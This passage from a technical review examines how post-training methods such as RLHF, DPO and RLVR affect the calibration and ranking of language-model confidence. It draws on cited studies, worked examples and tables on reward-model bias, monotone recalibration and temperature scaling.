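The derivation treats the probability of every response as freely adjustable. A real network produces all its probabilities from one set of weights, so changing them for one question also affects others. Fan adds that PPO and similar algorithms optimize approximations of the objective, and that his equivalence does not imply they reach the objective's optimum. Developers also stop training after a limited number of steps.

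*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports simulations of how far training can stray from the theoretical target. The reward was 1 for a valid output and 0 for any other, and the trained model was a simple one in which each token depended only on the one before. The eight random base models gave valid outputs between 25% and 42% of the time. With a weak KL penalty, training raised this share to nearly 100%, but the outputs lost almost all their variety and the model moved further from the target. Another model of the same simple kind came much closer to the target, although only 43% of its outputs were valid. Large language models are far more flexible, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in practice, but they do show that a KL penalty in the objective does not guarantee that the final probabilities follow the formula.

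### Rewards for confident wording

Even a perfect optimizer would reproduce the reward model's faults. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for one such fault in how reward models score verbalized confidence. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, where one response in each pair is marked as better. They added a line with a confidence score to the end of each response, drawn at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The prompt explained the scale.

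In the most informative test, the two responses were identical except for their stated confidence scores. The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence version, whether the response was originally the better or the worse of its pair. When Leng and colleagues gave the worse response a high confidence score and the better response a low one, the models chose the worse response far more often than they had without confidence scores. The tests included a reward model built for RLHF and a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the trained model's probabilities can serve as rewards.

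Under the formula for the optimum, if "Confidence: 9" gets a higher reward than "Confidence: 3" by the same amount for right and wrong answers, training raises the log-odds of writing 9 rather than 3 equally in both cases. Verbalized confidence rises without any gain in accuracy. This bias toward high confidence does not directly explain overconfidence in answer-token probabilities, because those depend on the rewards for choosing one answer over another.

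Leng and colleagues' results for ordinary PPO are less clear than their summary, which describes a general loss of calibration. For Llama3-8B with direct answers, the ECE of stated confidence fell on four of the six datasets. Accuracy rose on all four, by more than ECE fell. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, and by that estimate it rose slightly on all six datasets. On TruthfulQA, for example, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 46.5% and ECE fell from 0.461 to 0.425, which implies that average confidence rose from about 0.87 to 0.89.

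One control run tests the mechanism more directly. The prompts in the ordinary PPO run did not include instructions to give confidence scores, so the reward model had few to evaluate. The control run used the same biased reward model but added this instruction to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The ECE was higher than after ordinary PPO on five of the six datasets, and the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all of them, compared with 0.52 to 0.61 before PPO. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to give a high confidence score after nearly every answer. The repeated instruction also made the training prompts less varied, which may have contributed to these results.

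Older results suggest that the bias is mainly a penalty for doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project with questions about capital cities. Each response was only an opening such as "I think it's", with no city, so any difference in score came from the wording. Plain openings averaged 4.03. Adding certainty, as in "I'm certain it's", lowered the average to 0.82, and hedging lowered it to −1.86. Leng and colleagues compared responses with high confidence scores to responses with low ones, but not to the same responses without a confidence score, so their finding is compatible with this pattern.

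Zhou and colleagues found a weaker form of the same bias in the human judgements used to train that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model scored the plain versions almost 6 points higher, which would imply that raters nearly always choose them. This suggests that a reward model can exaggerate a mild human preference, though the comparison is rough because the raters saw complete texts that differed in many other ways.

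In an experiment with trivia questions, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty. Training that removes hedges therefore makes a model sound more confident, even if the training doesn't add expressions of certainty.

### The gradient argument

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that whether a training method preserves calibration depends on how it updates the weights. This explanation is more general, since it would apply even with an unbiased reward model. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes log loss, so it matches the frequencies in the data. PPO and GRPO multiply each update by the **advantage**, the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the model's current average. An answer with even a slight advantage gains probability at every update until the model is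 almost certain of it. DPO also uses a log loss, but to predict which of two answers people prefer. According to Xie and colleagues, it therefore keeps widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers and does not learn how often each answer is right.

The claim about supervised fine-tuning holds only if the training data are representative, a condition Xie and colleagues state, and the model does not memorize the data. A training set usually contains each question once, with a single answer, so a model that memorizes it gets the lowest loss by giving that answer a probability of 1. In Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, further passes over the data usually worsened calibration, which shows that training with log loss does not by itself keep a model calibrated.

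For PPO, the argument is right about the direction but omits the KL penalty. In the example with 70 and 30 questions, the advantage of answering A is $0.7 - (0.3 + 0.4q)$, or $0.4(1-q)$. It shrinks from 0.12 at $q = 0.7$ to 0.004 at $q = 0.99$, so the pressure weakens as the model becomes more certain but never reverses. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the log-odds stop rising at $0.4/\beta$ above their starting value. Xie and colleagues used $\beta = 0.001$ in their GRPO run, which would allow a rise of 400, far beyond practical certainty. With $\beta = 0.5$, the log-odds would rise by only 0.8, taking a probability of 0.7 to about 0.84.

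The argument also treats PPO and GRPO as alike, although an earlier experiment found a large difference between them. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and used the log-likelihood of the observed outcome as the reward. Stating the true probability maximizes the expected reward, so even a model that only maximizes reward should state calibrated values. On simulated data, the ECE was 0.005 with PPO and 0.239 with GRPO. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether altering a gene would have a strong effect on cells, it was 0.038 with PPO and 0.292 with GRPO.

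Bereket and Leskovec traced the difference to one step in GRPO, which divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and the model tries stating both 0.90 and 0.99. When the outcome occurs, the reward for 0.99 is 0.095 higher than the reward for 0.90. When it does not, the reward for 0.99 is 2.303 lower. On average, the reward for 0.99 is 0.38 lower, so training should discourage it. But dividing each pair of rewards by its standard deviation makes the two gaps equally large. Since 0.99 gets the higher reward 80% of the time, GRPO reinforces it. When they removed the division, the ECE fell to 0.002 on the simulated data and 0.036 on the gene data.

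These results do not refute Xie and colleagues' argument, because they concern a probability that the model states, while the argument concerns the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. They do show that updates based on advantages can preserve calibrated confidence when the reward is a proper scoring rule. The usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is not a proper scoring rule.

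DPO's loss has a finite optimum only if the data record disagreement between raters. If 70% of them prefer one answer, the loss is lowest when the log-odds shift by $\log(0.7/0.3)/\beta$, as in the formula for the KL optimum. With the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Xie and colleagues used, the shift is about 17, which multiplies the odds by about 23 million. If the data contain only one judgement of each pair, or if all raters agree, the loss keeps falling as the shift grows. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) describes how DPO's implicit rewards can then become infinite, so that $\beta$ no longer keeps the model close to its reference. In this respect the gradient argument describes DPO in practice fairly well.

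Xie and colleagues' own measurements fit their argument less well. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct further on seven tasks, and its average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.135 with GRPO and to 0.117 with DPO. They attribute the improvement to higher accuracy, but on TriviaQA without supporting documents, GRPO lowered the ECE from 0.255 to 0.191 while accuracy rose only from 54.2% to 54.4%. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning at Alibaba and was overconfident, so the comparison cannot show what a first round of GRPO or DPO would do to a calibrated model.

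## Why a monotone recalibration leaves a ranking intact

If preference training multiplies the log-odds of every two-option answer by the same positive factor, it distorts the confidence values but keeps the answers in the same order. The same is true of any **monotone recalibration**, which replaces each confidence value $s$ with $g(s)$, where $g$ is one increasing function shared by all answers. A user who moves the threshold from $t$ to $g(t)$ accepts exactly the same answers as before. Whether post-training behaves like such a function has to be tested empirically.

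### The proof

A function $g$ is strictly increasing if a larger input always gives a larger output, so that $s > t$ implies $g(s) > g(t)$. The reverse implication also holds. If $s$ is not greater than $t$, it is either equal to $t$, which makes $g(s) = g(t)$, or smaller, which makes $g(s) < g(t)$. In neither case is $g(s)$ greater than $g(t)$. Therefore

$$s > t \iff g(s) > g(t)$$

The same equivalence holds with $\ge$ in place of $>$. If $s_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $t$ is the threshold, it follows that

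$$\{i : s_i \ge t\} = \{i : g(s_i) \ge g(t)\}$$

Both sets contain the same answers, so they have the same coverage and the same selective risk. The **risk–coverage curve** plots selective risk against coverage at every threshold. Since each threshold $t$ has a counterpart $g(t)$ that gives the same point, the curve is unchanged, and so is the area under it (AURC). Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, use this area as their main measure of selective performance, where lower is better. The AUROC is also unchanged because it depends only on the order of the values. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) states the result for the AUROC and for accuracy at matching thresholds.

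Conversely, if two sets of confidence values put a finite list of answers in the same order, with the same ties, some strictly increasing function turns the first set into the second. If AUROC changes on the same answers, no such function exists, but an unchanged AUROC does not prove that one does, because different orders can have the same AUROC.

### What changes and what does not

The table shows two recalibrations of the 100 answers from the first section, 60 with confidence 0.9 (48 of them right) and 40 with confidence 0.6 (22 right). The first recalibration multiplies every log-odds by 2.5, which moves each confidence further from 0.5. The second replaces each confidence with the observed accuracy of the answers that share it.

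| | Sharpened | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 60 answers | 0.996 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Confidence in the 40 answers | 0.734 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Average confidence | 0.891 | 0.780 | 0.700 |
| ECE | 0.191 | 0.080 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.232 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Log loss | 0.968 | 0.604 | 0.575 |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Error among the top 60 answers | 20% | 20% | 20% |
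| Answers accepted at a threshold of 0.7 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Answers accepted at a threshold of 0.85 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the threshold stays at its old number. After sharpening, a threshold of 0.7 accepts all 100 answers, and the error rate rises from 20% to 30%. After recalibration, a threshold of 0.85 rejects every answer, even though the values are now perfectly calibrated on these answers.

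The proof covers a recalibration applied after averaging several confidence values for one answer, but recalibrating before averaging can change the ranking. Suppose that two prompts give one answer confidences of 0.50 and 0.99, and give another answer 0.80 both times. The averages are 0.745 and 0.80, so the second answer ranks higher. Converting each confidence to log-odds, a strictly increasing change, before averaging gives 2.30 and 1.39, so the first answer ranks higher.

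A monotone recalibration preserves a ranking, so it cannot improve one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) applies this to language models that score several candidate answers to the same prompt so that a system can pick the best. A strictly increasing recalibration of the scores leaves the same candidate on top. The paper lists ties as an exception and reports a tie rate of 67%, but equal scores stay equal under such a recalibration, so only the tie-breaking method can change which tied candidate wins.

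*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a model falls short of a perfect ranking. If the model's overall accuracy is $a$, a perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy up to coverage $a$ and accuracy $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The 100 answers above have an overall accuracy of 70%, so at 60% coverage a perfect ranking would have an error rate of 0%, compared with 20% for the actual ranking. No monotone recalibration can narrow that gap. Narrowing it requires more information about individual answers, for example from several separately trained networks.

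Confidence values that rank correctly can be calibrated. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that if the values meet their ranking condition, some monotone function turns them into the true chances of being right.

### Ties

The proof requires $g$ to be strictly increasing. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, guarantees only that $g$ never decreases. It fits a step function from confidence to observed accuracy, so different confidence values on the same step get the same recalibrated value.

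Suppose four answers have confidences 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and only the second and fourth are right. Accuracy should not fall as confidence rises, but here it falls from 1 to 0 between the second answer and the third. Isotonic regression averages these two, so the new values are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A threshold could previously accept any number of the answers, but now it cannot accept exactly two. A user who has time to check only two must choose between the tied answers in some other way.

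In this example the AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.875 because isotonic regression merged a wrongly ordered pair into a tie, which gets half credit. The gain was measured on the same answers used for fitting, and the ranking has not become more informative. On new answers, the original confidences may order such a pair correctly, and merging them then lowers the AUROC. A simple remedy is to report the isotonic value as the probability but sort by the original confidence.

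Descriptions of recalibration methods often overlook ties. Rabanser and Papernot say that isotonic regression and histogram binning preserve the order of answers and therefore the accepted set. Later in the same section, they advise against histogram binning because it gives all answers in a bin the same value, which destroys the order inside the bin. Isotonic regression has the same problem wherever its fit is flat, although the flat parts need not be as wide as the bins. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* proves its result for strictly increasing functions and then applies it to isotonic calibration, which can create new ties among the highest-scoring answers.

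Rounding can also create ties, even when the function is strictly increasing. With two options and 32-bit arithmetic, logit margins of 18 and 25 both round to a probability of exactly 1.

### One function for every answer

The other condition is that all answers go through the same function. Suppose a company finds its model overconfident on arithmetic but not on geography and fits a separate function for each subject.

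| Answer | Original confidence | After separate recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Geography 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Arithmetic 2 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Geography 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The order within each subject stays the same, but both geography answers now rank above both arithmetic answers. If the company accepts two of the four answers, it accepts the highest-ranked answer from each subject before the recalibration and both geography answers afterwards. If the new values are accurate, this change raises the expected accuracy of the accepted pair from 77.5% to 80%.

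Tae and Lee (2026), in *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection*, tested both kinds of recalibration on search systems. Their classifiers were small, mostly linear models that predicted how relevant a result was to a query. In one product-search dataset, the possible labels were exact match, substitute, complement and irrelevant. Tae and Lee kept the predicted labels fixed and changed only the confidence values. One version used a single strictly increasing curve for all predictions, while another fitted a separate curve for each predicted label.

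Averaged over all settings, the single curve lowered the log loss from 0.618 to 0.572 but left the AURC at 0.2775 and accuracy among the top half of predictions at 72.8%, as the proof implies. Separate curves lowered the AURC to 0.2273 and raised that accuracy to 78.0%. Most of the gain in ranking came from knowing the label, since adding one constant per label to the log-odds was enough to reduce the AURC to 0.2302.

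Separate curves helped because predictions with the same confidence had different accuracy depending on their label. On MSLR-WEB10K, a web-search dataset, the gap between accuracy and confidence differed by an average of 59.8 percentage points between the best and worst labels at similar confidence. On SciDocs, a collection of scientific documents, the difference was only 6.6 points, and separate curves slightly lowered accuracy among the top half of predictions. Reordering the list is therefore useful only if the groups differ in reliability and there is enough labelled data to measure the difference.

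Some methods give each item its own adjustment. Cattelan and Silva subtract the average from an image's logits, then divide by a measure of their overall size. This keeps the order of the classes within each image, so the predictions don't change, but the divisor varies from image to image. For one ImageNet classifier, no threshold on the original confidence could bring the error rate below 5%. After they tuned the confidence score, the same classifier reached 2% error at 55.3% coverage, an improvement that no increasing function shared by all images could have produced.

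A recalibration that combines several signals can be called monotone and still change a ranking. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use two steps to recalibrate models that answer questions about images. The first step is a weighted sum of token probability, verbalized confidence, the agreement between the two, and two further signals. They call it monotone because no weight is negative, so raising a signal never lowers the sum. But it can rank answers differently than token probability alone would, since an answer with a lower token probability may score higher on the other signals. The second step keeps the order the first produced, because it adds the same constant to the log-odds of every answer. They choose the constant so that average confidence equals accuracy.

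Adding an amount that varies between items can greatly change their order. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal Under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, studied a system that uses recordings of brain activity to identify which speech segment a person was hearing. It scores each candidate segment from the recording, then adds a score based on the context. This addition corrected some initially wrong predictions and left others wrong. Zhang and Liu measured how well the margin between the top two scores separated these two outcomes.

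Before the addition, the AUROC of the margin was between 0.30 and 0.33, whatever the initial rank of the correct segment. Afterwards it was 0.70 when the correct segment had started in second or third place, but only 0.39 when it had started between 21st and 50th. Applying the same increasing function to every old margin would have left the AUROC in each group unchanged. Over all final predictions, right and wrong, the AUROC was 0.87, and one could not tell from this value that the margin was misleading in the second group. The formula for the optimum in RLHF has the same additive form, with a reward term that can vary from question to question.

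### Temperature scaling across questions

When questions have more than two options, temperature scaling can change how they rank by the probability of the top answer, which is the value people usually set thresholds on. It is therefore not a monotone recalibration of that probability, even though it divides all the logits for every question by the same number $T$. Dividing by $T$ does preserve the order of the options within a question and the order of logit margins across questions, since every margin $m$ becomes $m/T$.

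To see why, let $d_j$ be the gap between the top logit and the logit of another option $j$. Dividing the softmax formula by its numerator gives the top probability at temperature $T$:

$$p_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}$$

With two options, the top probability $p_T$ depends on a single logit gap and strictly increases with it at every temperature, so changing the temperature cannot reorder the questions. With three or more options, $p_T$ depends on several gaps, and changing the temperature scales their contributions by different factors, which can reorder the questions.

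Consider two questions with four options each:

| Logits | Top probability at $T=1$ | Top probability at $T=2$ | Margin at $T=1$ | Margin at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.948 | 0.711 | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 0, −20, −20) | 0.881 | 0.731 | 2 | 1 |

At $T = 1$ the first question has the higher top probability, but at $T = 2$ the second does. The first question has three equally likely alternatives to the top answer, and the probability of each rises from 0.017 to 0.096. The second has only one likely alternative, whose probability rises from 0.119 to 0.269, while the other two remain negligible. The order of the top probabilities reverses at a temperature of about 1.82, but the order of the margins stays the same throughout.

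At very low temperatures, the smallest gap dominates the sum, so questions rank by their margins. At very high temperatures, all the gaps count equally, so questions with the same number of options rank by how far the top logit lies above the average logit. In between, the order can change more than once. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four classes. The images' top probabilities are 0.450, 0.400 and 0.380 at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.3$ they are 0.594, 0.771 and 0.575, so the second image ranks first. At $T = 3$ they are 0.328, 0.296 and 0.299, so the second image ranks last.

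This exception is easy to miss. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives temperature scaling as an example of monotone score calibration. Rabanser and Papernot also call it monotone in describing their experiments, although they explain earlier in the paper that it can reorder softmax probabilities.

Tae and Lee's results show both the rule and the exception. The table gives the ECE and AURC of plain confidence before and after temperature scaling on their six datasets.

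| Dataset | Number of labels | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI-Rerank-US | 2 | 0.183 → 0.013 | 0.385 → 0.385 |
| SciDocs | 2 | 0.210 → 0.014 | 0.398 → 0.398 |
| Alloprof-Rerank | 2 | 0.150 → 0.044 | 0.099 → 0.099 |
| WANDS | 3 | 0.006 → 0.006 | 0.091 → 0.091 |
| Amazon ESCI | 4 | 0.047 → 0.047 | 0.161 → 0.161 |
| MSLR-WEB10K | 5 | 0.292 → 0.070 | 0.605 → 0.557 |

On the three datasets with two labels, calibration improved greatly and the AURC stayed the same, as it must. On WANDS and Amazon ESCI, temperature scaling barely changed the ECE, which suggests that the fitted temperature was close to 1 and could reorder few predictions. Among the datasets with more than two labels, it improved calibration greatly only on MSLR-WEB10K, where the AURC also improved. The classifier was wrong on 60.6% of that dataset, so a random order would give an AURC of about 0.606. The original confidence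 ranked the predictions hardly better than chance, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The reordering can also make the ranking worse. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that dividing the logits of networks trained with log loss by about 15 lowered the average AUROC of their softmax confidence from 0.841 to 0.789. The AUROC fell steeply between $T = 1$ and $T = 10$ and then levelled off, which fits the order's tendency to settle at high temperatures. A temperature of 15 is far higher than the 2.5 that Anthropic's researchers used on their early RLHF models, so this result is weak evidence about the size of the effect at ordinary settings. When Rabanser and Papernot applied temperature scaling to image classifiers with 100 classes, calibration improved but selective accuracy hardly changed. Cattelan and Silva cite an earlier comparison of ImageNet classifiers in which temperature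 scaling improved selective performance for some models and worsened it for others. In their own experiments, they choose the temperature that gives the lowest AURC, which would be pointless if temperature could not affect the ranking.

A language model's softmax covers every token in the vocabulary unless the researcher restricts it to the answer letters, so the same temperature can produce different rankings depending on which tokens are included. Dividing the log-odds of the top probability alone by $T$ avoids any reordering, because the result is a strictly increasing function of that one number. With $T = 2$, the values 0.948 and 0.881 become 0.810 and 0.731, so the first question stays ahead.

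## Whether the ranking itself survives post-training

Post-training is certain to preserve a ranking only if it changes every answer's confidence by the same increasing function. Rewards that vary from question to question can break this condition, so whether the ranking survives has to be measured. This requires testing the same model before and after post-training, because testing the chat model alone can show only that its confidence ranks answers usefully.

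### Fourteen chat models

The broadest evidence that chat models have a usable ranking comes from Plaut and colleagues, who took 21,407 questions from five multiple-choice datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of a text), MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande (deciding which of two people or things a sentence refers to). They put each question to all 14 models in two phrasings, for a total of 599,396 prompts, and calculated a separate AUROC for each combination of model, dataset and phrasing.

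Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not noticeably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which Plaut and colleagues interpret as no correlation. But with only 14 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration may still improve moderately with accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was much stronger, at 0.83. The table lists the models by accuracy, and its last column shows how many of the ten combinations of dataset and phrasing had an AUROC different from 0.5 at p < 0.0001.

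| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 | 6 |
| Falcon 40B | 44.2% | 0.596 | 7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.7% | 0.601 | 6 |
| Yi 6B | 52.1% | 0.668 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 0.635 | 10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | 10 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 10 |
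| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 10 |
| Yi 34B | 69.0% | 0.675 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 10 |

With 6,000 WinoGrande questions, Mistral 7B's AUROC of 0.540 was statistically significant in both phrasings, but a ranking that weak is of little use for thresholding. Accuracy also doesn't reliably predict how well an individual model ranks its answers. SOLAR and Mixtral answered more than two thirds of the questions correctly but ranked their answers about as well as Llama 2 13B, which answered fewer than half correctly.

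Lucky guesses may explain part of the correlation. Suppose a model answers some questions correctly without guessing, guesses at random on the rest, and has lower confidence in every guess than in any other answer. A lucky guess counts as correct but has the same low confidence as an unlucky one, which lowers the AUROC. The 14 models averaged 54.4% on MMLU, which has four options per question. A model with that accuracy would answer 39% of the questions without guessing and have an AUROC of about 0.86. On WinoGrande, which has two options, the average was 59.3%, so the same model would answer only 19% without guessing and have an AUROC of about 0.66.

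The actual average AUROCs were 0.685 on MMLU and 0.579 on WinoGrande, the lowest of the five datasets. Plaut and colleagues suspect that WinoGrande's deliberately tricky wording is responsible, and note that accuracy was no lower there than on the other datasets. But far more of the correct answers on WinoGrande are lucky guesses. A more accurate model has a smaller share of lucky guesses among its correct answers, so its AUROC can be higher even if its confidence values are no better at identifying guesses.

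### A ranking that exists and one that was preserved

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. GPT-4 Turbo's AUROC of 0.855 rules out complete erasure in that model. But they tested no base models, so their results cannot show how much of the ranking was lost. Llama 2 70B's AUROC of 0.694 could be a fall from 0.80 or a rise from 0.60. Tian and colleagues' comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B suggests a fall, though their measure also depends on accuracy.

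Even with both versions, a change in AUROC is hard to interpret, because post-training changes which answers are right. Suppose a model answers five questions with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and gets the third and fifth wrong. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Further training then corrects the fifth answer without changing any of the confidences. The only wrong answer is now the one at 0.7, and just two of the four right answers rank above it. The AUROC falls to 0.50, although the order of the questions is the same and accuracy has risen from 60% to 80%.

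Only the AUROC after training matters to someone choosing a threshold. A comparison meant to show that training preserves a ranking should also report accuracy, so that readers can see how much the set of errors changed.

### One model, three kinds of further training

Li, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison of three post-training methods in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that had already been instruction-tuned, on the same mixture of mathematics problems. The first copy was trained by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions produced by a larger model, the second by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the third by on-policy distillation, in which the copy generates its own solutions and the larger model supplies target probabilities for every token.

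They calculated confidence at each position $\ell$ from the 20 most likely next tokens:

$$c_\ell = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in V_k} \log p(v \mid s_\ell), \qquad k = 20$$

Here $s_\ell$ is the text so far and $V_k$ is the set of those 20 tokens. The value is the negative of the average log-probability, so it is large when one token has nearly all the probability and the other 19 have almost none. With three tokens instead of 20, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 2.0, compared with 1.1 for three equal probabilities.

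This value can rank answers differently from the probability of the top token. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.3999 and 0.0001 give a value of 3.5, which is higher than the value in the example with a top probability of 0.90, because the very unlikely third token accounts for most of the average. The results of Li and colleagues therefore don't directly apply to answer-token probabilities.

They began by measuring this confidence at the first token of the response, before any reasoning. They sampled many solutions to each problem and counted the problem as solved if the most common final answer was right. The AUROC measures how well confidence ranked solved problems above unsolved ones. For completed solutions, they averaged confidence over all tokens, kept the 10% of solutions with the highest average for each problem, and chose the answer by a vote among them. The table gives averages over four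 benchmarks.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, top 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RLVR | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After RLVR, confidence before reasoning ranked problems worse than chance, with an AUROC below 0.5 on all four benchmarks. The most reliable figures come from MATH500, a set of 500 problems, where the AUROC fell from 0.613 to 0.255. The majority vote was wrong on about 84 of the 500 problems after RLVR, enough to keep the standard error near 0.03. Its accuracy was 81.1% before RLVR and 83.2% after, so a large change in the number of errors cannot explain the fall in AUROC.

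With an AUROC of 0.255, the confidence values still carried information about correctness, since reversing their order would give 0.745, better than the original model. But a user who kept the high-confidence problems would have kept the ones the model was more likely to get wrong, and could have detected the reversal only with labelled answers.

In the same RLVR model, letting only the most confident 10% of completed solutions vote raised accuracy by 5.4 points. Doing so made almost no difference in the original model and lowered accuracy by about five points in the other two versions. So RLVR seems to have improved the ranking of completed solutions, although it made another ranking much worse.

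Li and colleagues traced the difference to token position. In the RLVR model, right and wrong solutions had nearly the same confidence at the start and separated once the model had committed to an approach. After supervised fine-tuning, right solutions had modestly higher confidence throughout most of the text. After distillation, wrong solutions had higher confidence in the later part.

They then averaged confidence only over the part of each solution that looked most reliable for each version, which they chose by inspecting results on the AIME 2024 problems. For the RLVR model this was the last 40%, and the accuracy of the top-10% vote rose slightly, from 62.8% to 63.3%. For the distilled model it was the first 60%, and accuracy rose from 53.5% to 55.0%. An ordinary vote reached 58.5%, so the distilled model's ranking was still not good enough to use.

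The RLVR model's gain is less certain than the average suggests, because more than four fifths of it came from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have only 30 problems each. The largest improvement, from 29.3% to 40.7% on AIME 2025, is a difference of between three and four problems. Li and colleagues repeated every experiment five times with new samples, which reduces the noise from sampling but not the uncertainty from having so few problems. The gain on MATH500 was 3.5 points.

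The study also covers only one starting model and only mathematics. It concerns RLVR, so it cannot show the effect of a reward model fitted to human preferences. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so it hardly restrained the training. Because the starting model was already instruction-tuned, the comparison leaves out the step from base model to chat model.

### Ranking problems and ranking solutions

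For the RLVR model, the AUROC before reasoning compares different problems, while the vote compares solutions to the same problem. A system that sends its least certain answers to a human reviewer has to compare answers to different questions, so a better vote does not show that such a system would work.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compares these two uses directly, averaging four kinds of token confidence over complete responses and testing them across several models and datasets. In all 60 combinations, confidence was better at ranking different questions than at ranking several responses to one question, and in 34 of them the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. This makes it plausible that confidence would also rank the RLVR model's completed solutions well across problems, but the voting experiment does not test this.

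Confidence at the first token is sometimes useful. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests six confidence signals on two question-answering datasets with three instruction-tuned models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first-token signal had the highest AUROC in five of the six combinations of model and dataset and was within 0.002 of the best in the other. It likely works better here than in step-by-step solutions because a short factual answer often begins with the answer itself, while a step-by-step solution usually begins with an introductory phrase.

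### Losses and gains in other models

Other before-and-after comparisons also show changes in both directions. In *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026), a LLaMA model answered questions about scientific and technical documents. The AUROC of its answer probabilities fell from 0.760 to 0.602 after fine-tuning on that subject area. Recalculating the probabilities at temperatures of 0.5, 2 and 5 did not recover the lost ranking, with AUROCs between 0.589 and 0.599. An earlier run with a faulty prompt template had given 0.649, which shows how much the prompt format alone can affect the AUROC.

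*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes training that instead improved the ranking. The training aimed to make models better at judging whether they know an answer. It raised the AUROC to about 0.75 in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, from a starting value of 0.601 in the 3-billion-parameter model. Post-training can therefore improve a ranking when the training objective rewards self-knowledge, which the usual rewards for preferred or correct answers do not.

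Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, examined ordinary post-training in five pairs of base and instruct models on 22,267 factual questions. Their main finding is that the number of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 rose by a factor of 10 to 35. They also followed Tülu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers with confidence above 0.95.

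| Stage | Answers at or above 0.95 | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4% | 8.0% |
| DPO | 24.1% | 11.6% |
| RLVR | 28.5% | 13.5% |

At a fixed threshold of 0.95, the error rate more than tripled over the four stages. This does not show that the ranking got worse. Four times as many answers passed the threshold in the final version as in the base model, which could also happen if post-training had stretched the confidence scale without reordering the answers. Comparing error rates with the same number of answers accepted from each version would test the ranking.

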